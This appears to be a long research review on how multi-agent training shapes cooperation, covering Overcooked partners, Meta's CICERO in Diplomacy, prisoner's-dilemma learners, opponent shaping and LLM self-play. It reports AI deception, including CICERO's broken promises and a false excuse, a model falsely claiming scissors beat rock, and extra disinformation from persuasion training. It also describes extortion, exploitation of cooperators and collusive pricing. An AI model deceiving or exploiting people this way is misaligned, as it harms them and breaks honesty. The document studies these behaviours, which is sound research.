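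Hidden-utility training is a partial exception because it separates the agent's payoff, which is the game's score, from the partner's, which is a private reward. The agent learns that partners can want different things, and that it often scores more by going along with them. But training still favours w = 0, because the agent is rewarded only for the game's score. The agent helps the tomato lover because a finished tomato soup scores more than a spoiled pot.

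Suppose there is time for one more soup and the pot is empty. The soup will be ready in time if the agent fills the pot with onions, but probably not if it waits for the human's tomatoes. An agent with w = 0 uses the onions, however much the human wants tomato soup. Designers know the training partner's private reward because the program sets it, so they could train for a positive w by making it part of the agent's reward, but hidden-utility self-play doesn't do this.

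Trials with people, like the training, don't test how an agent treats a partner whose interests conflict with its own. Strouse and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each soup delivered, so the human and the agent both gained from every delivery. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in line with its partners' preferences or welfare.

The same techniques can also make agents better opponents. Fictitious Co-Play takes its name from fictitious self-play, in which competitive agents train against past versions of one another. An agent that can quickly judge a stranger's skill and predict what they will do next can use this to help or beat them. Jha and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an approach like theirs might produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

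Training with varied partners therefore solves much of the coordination problem in these kitchens, but it can't fix a goal conflict unless the partners' payoffs also vary and the agent has a reason to respond to them. Varied partners may have more effect on an agent's goals in a social dilemma, where the agent's payoff differs from its partner's.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Designers can steer an agent towards the conventions that people use instead of preparing it for every possible one. Yang and colleagues argue that human data will remain necessary wherever the details of people's imperfect play matter, but they found a way to use less of it. They trained a network by self-play across many kitchens and then adjusted it to imitate recordings of human play, so it needed the recordings only to learn how people differ from good play.

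An imitation model usually plays worse than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept such a model as an anchor and let the agent improve on it. If τ is the imitation policy, their agent chooses the policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the agent's average score against the other players' current policies. The second term is a penalty for departing from human play. KL(π ‖ τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions a of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the agent often takes actions that people almost never take. The best policy has a simple form, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

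τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average score that follows from action a. When the coefficient λ is very large, the agent simply imitates people. When λ is close to zero, it plays whatever scores best and the anchor hardly matters.

A made-up example shows why λ matters in self-play. Two cooks get 1 point if they go round the kitchen in the same direction and 0 if they don't, and people go clockwise 80% of the time. With λ = 0.5, self-play has only one equilibrium, in which each copy goes clockwise about 96% of the time. This agent matches a human partner in 78% of games, compared with 68% for an exact imitator, because it follows the human convention more consistently than people do. With λ = 0.1, there is a second equilibrium, in which both copies almost always go anticlockwise. An agent that settles there matches a human in only about 20% of games. The penalty therefore has to be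 strong enough to rule out conventions people rarely use, but weak enough to let the agent avoid human mistakes.

### Diplomacy and CICERO

The board game Diplomacy was the hardest test of this method. Seven players each control a European power around 1901, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Units are equally strong, so a player usually needs someone else's support to advance. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the full game, they also negotiate privately before each turn, but their promises aren't binding.

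In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without human data to play Diplomacy with no talking between players. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, the agent became stronger than the best humans. In the seven-player game, it did well among copies of itself, but alone among six agents built from human games, it won less than one-seventh, the share expected of an equal player. An agent built from human games also did badly among six of the self-play agents. This is the lever problem on a much larger scale. The agent had learned a way of playing that worked only when most of the players shared it, even though each player was competing for its own share.

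*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), from the same research group, added the penalty for departing from human play. During planning, the algorithm assumes each player's penalty weight, λ, is drawn from a range of values, because some people stay closer to typical human play than others. The agent plays with a small λ. Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games.

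CICERO, which Meta presented later that year in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, played the full game with negotiation. A planning module trained by human-regularised self-play predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose CICERO's own moves. A language model trained on messages from human games then generated messages to the other players, based partly on the planned moves. Other programs filtered out nonsensical or strategically harmful messages. In 40 games in an online league, CICERO averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

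Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. One of them, Mike Lewis, said it was designed never to backstab intentionally, because its messages matched the moves it planned at the time, although it could later change its plan. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England trusted it. In another game, it attacked an ally after agreeing not to. In a third, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

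The two sides partly disagree about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require intent. Meta's defence depends on what CICERO was planning to do when it sent the message. A promise that matched the plan but was later broken could be honest by Meta's standard and still be deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, if breaking promises regularly helped CICERO win. Meta's defence may cover the attack on the ally, but it is much weaker for the promise to England, which contradicted an agreement CICERO had already made. The claim about a girlfriend was plainly false, but it looks more like an imitation of how people excuse themselves than part of a plan to win.

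Meta's team acknowledged that CICERO sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans. A false promise could therefore come from the planner or from a mistake by the language model. The messages alone aren't enough to tell which, but comparing each disputed message with the moves CICERO was planning at that moment would help.

Deception doesn't seem to explain most of CICERO's success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen further games with people and concluded that CICERO won through strategy and was fairly poor at deceiving and persuading.

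Whether CICERO planned a betrayal in advance or changed its plan at the last minute makes little difference to an ally. CICERO learned from human-regularised training which moves people were likely to make and which alliances they would probably accept, and this dealt with the coordination failure that had held back the agent trained from scratch. But its planner still valued moves by CICERO's own expected score, and the regularisation penalty only kept those moves close to human play, in a game where people often betray each other. An ally could therefore count on it only while CICERO expected to score more from the alliance than from attacking.

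## Why do self-interested learners defect, and which rewards and learning rules change that?

Agents much simpler than CICERO also stop cooperating when defecting earns more reward, and in a social dilemma a short calculation shows why. Designers can change an agent's goal by rewarding it for the other player's success as well as its own. Or they can keep the reward the same and change how the agent learns, so that it discovers that cooperating earns it more. Changing the reward tends to produce cooperators that defectors can exploit. Changing the learning rule has produced some agents that resist exploitation, but their goal still doesn't include the other player's success.

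### The arithmetic of defection

In computer experiments, the prisoner's dilemma usually awards points instead of jail terms:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that the co-player cooperates with probability p. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 points when the co-player cooperates too and nothing otherwise, which averages 3p. If it defects, it averages 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore gains

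(1 + 4p) − 3p = 1 + p

points, which is positive for every p.

Because of this gain, a learning algorithm steadily makes the agent less likely to cooperate. If the agent cooperates with probability q and its partner with probability p, the agent's average score is 1 + 4p − q(1 + p), which always rises when q falls. Defecting instead of cooperating gains 2 points against a partner who always cooperates and 1 point against one who always defects, so the incentive to defect is twice as strong against the cooperator. Two learners that start by cooperating half the time average 2.25 points each, but as each improves its own play against the other, both end up with 1.

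Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, but learners may not find it. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability c after the agent has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected. Over many rounds, always cooperating averages 3c points per round and always defecting averages 1 + 4d. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so c is 1 and d is 0. Against it, cooperating averages 3 points and defecting averages 1. An untrained network barely reacts to what the agent did, so c and d are both near 1/2. Against it, cooperating averages about 1.5 points and defecting about 3. Each learner therefore stops cooperating before the other has learned to reward it. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found this pattern in 1996, when their learners cooperated with a fixed tit-for-tat player but pairs of learners often ended in mutual defection.

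### Dilemmas that take many steps

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single choice. In 2017, Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind proposed sequential social dilemmas, in which agents have to learn a long series of movements to cooperate or defect.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired. Agents that learned independently from their own rewards rarely fired when apples were plentiful, but fired much more often when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey, and any agent close to the catch shares in the reward. The larger the reward for a joint catch, the more the agents hunted together.

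Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. A plausible reason is that aiming the beam is the harder skill in Gathering, while hunting together is the harder skill in Wolfpack, so a more capable learner gets better at whichever skill the game rewards. The aggression in Gathering needn't reflect hostility, because an agent that is indifferent to its rival (w = 0) has enough reason to fire when apples are scarce.

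### Giving the agent a stake in the other's score

The most direct remedy is to add the co-player's points to the agent's reward, multiplied by a weight w. If the agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player averages 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. If the agent defects, the co-player averages 1 − p. Cooperating thus costs the agent 1 + p points and gives the co-player 4 − p, so it is the better choice when

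w > (1 + p)/(4 − p).

The threshold for w is 1/4 if the co-player is certain to defect and 2/3 if it is certain to cooperate. An agent with w above 2/3 always cooperates. An agent with w = 1/2 cooperates when the co-player will probably defect, but defects when the chance that the co-player will cooperate is above 2/3. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two motives to defect, and a weight of 1/2 removes only one of them. It removes the fear of ending up with nothing against a defector, but not the greed for the 2 extra points from exploiting a cooperator.

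Inequity aversion, which Edward Hughes and colleagues brought from economics into multi-agent learning in 2018, does the opposite. In the two-player version, the agent's reward is its own score, minus α times the amount by which the other player is ahead, minus β times the amount by which the agent itself is ahead. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, so once β exceeds 2/5 the agent prefers to return the cooperation. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, which is never better than the 1 point from mutual defection, so the agent still defects against defectors.

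Whether two such agents end up cooperating depends on how often they cooperate at the start. With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), an agent does better by cooperating only if it expects the other to cooperate more than half the time. With α = 1, that threshold rises to six times in seven.

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in two group games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Guilt helped in Cleanup, where guilty agents did more of the cleaning. Envy helped in Harvest, where envious agents punished those who took too much. But envy has an unwelcome side. When the agent is behind, its reward is (1 + α) times its own score minus α times the other's, so w = −α/(1 + α), which is negative. Designers who add envy to protect a common resource also give the agent a motive to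 harm anyone who is ahead of it, including a human. (When the agent is ahead, w = β/(1 − β), and at β = 2/5 this is 2/3, the same threshold as before.)

### Randomised social preferences

An agent with a high fixed w is easy to exploit. Against a permanent defector, it gets 0 each round while the defector gets 5. Bowen Baker, who had worked on the hide-and-seek agents, also argues against training agents that always cooperate. If agents meet only cooperators in training, nobody can say how they will respond when they first meet a defector.

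Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead varied how much the agents cared about one another:

1. At the start of each game, the program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain a single agent.
2. Within each group, it draws random weights that decide how much of each member's reward comes from its own points and how much from the other members' points.
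3. It shows each agent these weights with random errors added, and tells the agent how large the errors are likely to be. The likely size differs from agent to agent, so one may know quite well who its friends are while another has little idea.
4. The agents play and learn from the mixed rewards, and the program draws everything afresh for the next game.

In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always takes 2 points from the agent and gives the other player 4, so an agent gains by cooperating unconditionally when w, the weight it puts on the other player's score relative to its own, is above 1/2. The random draws put w above 1/2 in about three eighths of two-player games and at 0 in half of them, because the agents are in separate groups. An agent that is unsure which kind of game it is in can learn from its partner's moves, since a partner who knows that they share rewards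 will probably cooperate. This rewards policies that reciprocate cooperation. Once such policies are common, even an agent whose w is 0 gains by cooperating.

Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where each received only its own points and knew this. Selfishly trained agents always defected. The agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other and reciprocated, defecting more against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty made this reciprocity more stable. When agents in the same group shared rewards equally and knew who was in their group, reciprocity never emerged, presumably because they could identify their group members from the reward weights and did not need to watch what anyone did.

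With three players taking turns, the agents also learned to judge others by reputation. Baker kept one agent out of the game while it watched another player either always cooperate or always defect, then had the two play a single round. The watching agent usually cooperated with a cooperator and defected against a defector, although the two had never played together. Agents trained without uncertainty did not learn this. The agents were less good at remembering allies. An agent that had built some rapport with a partner later cooperated with it more often than with a defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from reliably.

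These results show that training can produce reciprocity without giving the agent a lasting concern for its co-players, because its reward in the test included no share of theirs. Cooperation can also exclude an agent. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, agents trained with uncertain preferences died less often than selfish ones. But up to 90% of the deaths in a game fell on one agent, because the other two had allied and kept it away from the food.

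Baker also warns that if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other from then on. Each then averages 2.5 points instead of 3, and a further accident can leave them both defecting indefinitely.

### Shaping how the co-player learns

An ordinary learner treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment, although the co-player is learning too. In opponent shaping, an agent's learning accounts for how its own actions change what the co-player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

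Write θ1 and θ2 for the numbers inside the two agents' policies, and V1(θ1, θ2) and V2(θ1, θ2) for their expected scores. An ordinary learner changes θ1 in the direction that raises V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA learner assumes that the co-player is about to take a learning step Δθ2 to improve its own score, and tries to raise

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2).

This adds a term to the ordinary update, proportional to

(∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2).

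The first factor measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy. The second measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the co-player's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains if the co-player cooperates more, and it can make the co-player learn to do so by cooperating after the co-player cooperates and defecting after it defects. The extra term therefore pushes the agent towards something like tit-for-tat.

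Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners almost always defected, averaging −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

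When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, it averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. The ordinary learner still did better than it would have against another ordinary learner. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) described the strategies LOLA finds as "self-interested yet collaborative", which fits these results. LOLA leaves w at 0 and gets the co-player to cooperate because that raises its own reward. When the co-player can't shape its learning in return, the LOLA learner gains more.

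Shaping can also be hostile. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended it to language models and reports that one model can influence what another learns simply by playing with it. The paper's agents could steer co-players into positions where they could be exploited.

LOLA requires the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them based on its behaviour. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is that player's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time, while ordinary learners took coins of either colour. The amount of computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

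### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed, avoids most of this cost. Its central quantity is the advantage, the amount by which an action turns out better for a player than that player's expected score at that point. Ordinary learning reinforces an agent's action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A1(t). Advantage Alignment instead uses

A1(t) + β · γ · A2(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A1(k),

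where A2(t) is the co-player's advantage and the sum runs over all earlier times k. The discount γ makes recent rounds count for more, and β sets the strength of the extra term (it has nothing to do with the β in inequity aversion).

The formula in effect gives the co-player's advantage a weight,

w(t) = β · γ · Σ γ^(t−k) · A1(k),

that changes during the game. If the agent has recently done better than expected, w(t) is positive and training reinforces actions that help the co-player. If it has recently done worse, w(t) is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. Counting only the points from the current round, training favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when w(t) exceeds the familiar threshold, (1 + p)/(4 − p).

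The method derives this apparent gratitude and resentment from self-interest. It assumes that the more an action benefits the co-player, the more often the co-player chooses it. The agent can therefore encourage helpful actions by ensuring that they lead to good results for the co-player. Designers also have to choose β carefully, because the agent still learns to be greedy if β is too small. If β is too large, the agent can raise the extra term by doing badly itself and then hurting the co-player, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

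### Language models in three dilemmas

Language models start with cooperative habits from human writing and from training to be helpful. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether these habits survive self-play in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the actions A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.
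- Split No-Comm, where players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and both state at the same time how many of each they want. If they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.
- Trust-and-Split, where players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange one message each before making their requests, and see each other's hands afterwards.

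Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary self-play, with each copy learning from its own score. Every family became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with more than the greedy payoff but drifted down to it after about six hours of training on a single processor. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much of everything as possible. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

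That last result suggests that the trained models put little weight on the other player. If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the losing hand gains 5 points from this, while the other player loses 50, so any agent with w above 0.1 would do better to leave the coins. The models' cooperative habits did not preserve even this much concern for the other player, at least within the game.

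Piche and colleagues also trained Trust-and-Split agents to maximise the two players' total score, equivalent to w = 1. Pairs of these cooperators averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum of 50. But when they played the greedy agents, the cooperators averaged 17.5 and the greedy agents averaged 50.6. In the other two games, the researchers wrote fixed rules for cooperators and defectors.

They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round against defectors. The table gives average scores in the other games, with the score of the first-named player first:

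| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents scored nearly as much against defectors as a defector would have. They also resisted an opponent trained specifically to beat them. When Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new Qwen model against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward.

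GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, did worse in the same position. It was set to reason only briefly, and the new model was exploiting it after about 50 training steps. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly.

### Does reciprocity need the threat of retaliation?

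In two of the three games, the Advantage Alignment agents on average took more than their share from an unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates. This is worrying because a person who can't see what an agent has done, or has no way to respond, is in much the same position as that cooperator.

The averages may exaggerate this. Two of the eight runs in each of these games failed and ended at roughly the greedy payoff. If the agents from those runs treated cooperators as ordinary defectors do, a rough calculation gives the other six an average of about 43 points in Trust-and-Split, against 44 for the cooperators, which would mean they did not exploit the cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 against 114, which would mean they still exploited the cooperators somewhat.

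In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with unconditional cooperators although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. They also seem to have kept cooperating with each other to the end, since pairs of agents averaged 2.96 points a round in the three runs that Piche and colleagues used to compare versions of the method. They would have averaged 2.8 if they had cooperated for nine rounds and both defected in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate.

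So a learned habit of reciprocity can outlast the threat that produced it, at least for a while. But the agents had trained against current and past copies of themselves, many of which retaliated, so they may not have discovered that other players don't. Nothing in their reward would stop them from learning this. Against a player who always cooperates, c and d are both 1, and always defecting earns 5 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. Researchers could test this by continuing to train a reciprocal agent with partners who can't see its moves and measuring how quickly its cooperation disappears.

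The method isn't yet reliable either. Olmo 3, a model from another family, was trained three times with the settings used for Qwen, and each time its output degenerated into malformed text. Training also needs access to both players' rewards, which a developer has in self-play but generally doesn't have when the other player is a human or another company's agent.

### Cooperation by way of mutual extortion

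Piche and colleagues found that every run became greedy when they removed the shaping term, even though the agents still trained against a store of their own past versions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that a different kind of variety in co-players can produce cooperation without a shaping term.

Their agents are small networks that read the whole history of a game as they play. Each game is 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed player defined, like the policies in the LOLA experiment, by five probabilities. The program draws these probabilities at random. Nobody tells the agent which kind of player it faces. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under each of two learning algorithms.

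The explanation depends on extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one extortionate strategy cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Result of the last round | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Both defected | 0 |

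A player who always defects against this strategy ends up with 1 point a round. A player who always cooperates does better, averaging 1.91, but the extortioner then averages 3.73 and so gets most of the benefit.

Weis and colleagues broke their result into steps, first training an agent only against the random fixed players. It learned to work out within a game how its opponent was playing and to switch to a best response. This is called in-context learning, because the agent adapts to what it has seen without changing its parameters.

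They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two agents that had learned extortion against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, both did so during the game, and further training reinforced the change until the agents cooperated.

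The last step works only if the agents adapt. Two copies of the fixed strategy in the table would end up defecting forever, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. The learning agents escaped this because each responded to the other's pressure.

Two control experiments support the explanation. Without the random fixed players, the agents had no need to learn to adapt, and they ended up defecting. They also ended up defecting when the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing. In that case, an agent could play a suitable response to each fixed player and defect against other learners without adapting during the game.

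Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in large language models, which already learn in context and have trained on very varied behaviour. But the models that Piche and colleagues trained had both properties before self-play began, and they still became greedy. The choice of partners may explain the difference. A model that is becoming greedy has past versions that are mostly just somewhat less greedy, whereas random fixed players include some that reward cooperation and some that punish it. The experiments also differ in the number of rounds and the type of network. Training Qwen against a wide pool of fixed strategies, without Advantage Alignment, would help show which difference matters.

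Even if the process extends to language models, it isn't obviously reassuring for people, because cooperation emerged only when both sides could apply pressure. A human who picks the best response to whatever the agent does resembles the frozen agent in the second step, which the new agent learned to extort.

### Moral rewards for language models

In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the two players' total score, again equivalent to w = 1. The deontological, or duty-based, reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round.

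These rewards lead to different treatment of defectors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a utilitarian agent cooperates even with a permanent defector, because their combined payoff is then 5 instead of 2. The deontological rule forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated but allows it against someone who has just defected. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage language models to cooperate but can make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

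Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other two-player, two-action games. An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that the model generalised a moral principle. The objection is fair, because "raise the total", "keep faith with cooperators" and "pick the action that usually counts as cooperative" lead to the same choices in many small games, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun's training levels.

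Changing the payoffs would distinguish some of these goals. Suppose exploiting a cooperator earned 9 points instead of 5. The players' combined score would then be 9 when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate, so a utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator. An agent that reciprocates cooperation, or that merely recognises the usual cooperative action, should still cooperate.

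An and Du trained Qwen-3-4B on written moral dilemmas instead of games and tested it on dilemmas it had not seen. Its choices moved strongly towards the moral theory it was trained on, more for utilitarianism than for deontology. This is better evidence that a moral framework can carry over to new situations, but the model only chose between two described actions and did not risk losing points or being exploited by another player.

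Imitation learning, rather than reinforcement learning, produced the furthest transfer to another strategic game. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on calculated choices in economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned from the choices of a purely self-interested player, and the other from those of a player who also asks, in the spirit of Kant, what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

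Both versions endorsed self-driving cars that save the greatest number of people, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy one when its own family would be at risk. The versions also differed when they set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, both versions and the original GPT-4o charged more than the competitive price, with the original charging the most and the Kantian version the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the Kantian version charged well below it.

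Training on a few simple games can therefore affect behaviour in quite different ones. But the pricing results don't show a general tendency to cooperate with the other player. The sellers would have earned more if both had kept prices high, at the buyers' expense, and the Kantian version was the least inclined to keep them high. That may be good for buyers, but the payoffs in the training games didn't include effects on anyone outside the game, so it is hard to say whether the model had learned to consider buyers or was just less responsive to profit.

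Fixed moral rewards are also simple and inflexible and can't adapt to what different users want, as Tennant et al. acknowledge in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*. They propose combining these rewards with ones learned from people's preferences, so that an agent would keep a few explicit principles while adjusting to the person it works with.

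## Does competitive training change how language models behave outside the contest?

Training on economic games changed how GPT-4o set prices as a seller, so what a language model learns in one game can affect what it does in another. But nobody appears to have tested directly whether winning contests makes a model less honest or less cooperative in its ordinary work. Researchers have instead measured how models behave within the contest they trained for, or how well they reason afterwards. Some contests made models more deceptive and others made them safer, depending largely on who picked the winner and whether harmful behaviour helped a model win.

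### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. In all three tasks, the instructions told them to stay faithful to the source. Training had three steps:

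1. The model writes two messages about the same item, reasoning privately before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 audience members with different biographies (one is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each comments on the two messages and picks one.
3. The model trains to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. This is called rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also trains to predict the audience's comments.

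El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages about new items for harm. The checks were fairly narrow. A speech or post counted as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. For example, one model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. In the sales task, one model said a watch had a silicone case, though the description didn't mention silicone.

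The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. Only the engagement figures come from the same model trained by the same method. The table puts gains and harms from the same training together:

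| Model, task and method | Choices won against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, sales, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Llama, elections, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
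| Qwen, social media, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

(Harm here means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.)

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger, at about 31 more posts per thousand. But Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, and Qwen's misleading pitches became more common although its sales hardly improved. Winning and deceiving are therefore less closely linked than the summary suggests.

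Harm still rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, harm rose in 13 of 20. Misleading pitches and populist language became more common with both audiences, while changes in the other harms depended on the audience. The gains in persuasion also extended to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices.

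This isn't strict self-play. The same model writes both messages, but neither is a reply to the other, and the model doesn't face a rival that improves as it does. The deception also harms the audience rather than the rival. The deception may not depend on competition, because training on ratings of one pitch at a time would also reward embellishment. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human approval can teach a model to write convincing but wrong answers.

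El and Zou measured harm only in the three tasks they used to train their models. The models became somewhat less truthful as sellers, campaigners and influencers, but nobody checked whether a model that had learned to exaggerate about watch cases would also exaggerate when giving medical advice.

### Zero-sum games and reasoning

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used strict self-play, with one model playing both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. The winner of each game received +1 and the loser −1, and training adjusted the model's written reasoning as well as its moves.

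One role in a game can be easier to win from than the other, as the first player's is in tic-tac-toe. The program therefore keeps a running average, b, of the reward for each role in each game, and reinforces a player's turns in proportion to

R − b,

where R is the reward it has just received. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

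Self-play training on games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%. Liu and colleagues think that habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values carried over from the games to mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points. It had already been trained to follow instructions, so part of Qwen's larger gain may have come from learning to answer questions in an orderly way.

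These results show that competitive training can affect a model's behaviour well outside the contest. But Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on reasoning tests and seven other games. The reasoning tests don't measure honesty or cooperation, and the game scores measure how well a model plays rather than how it treats someone it doesn't need to beat.

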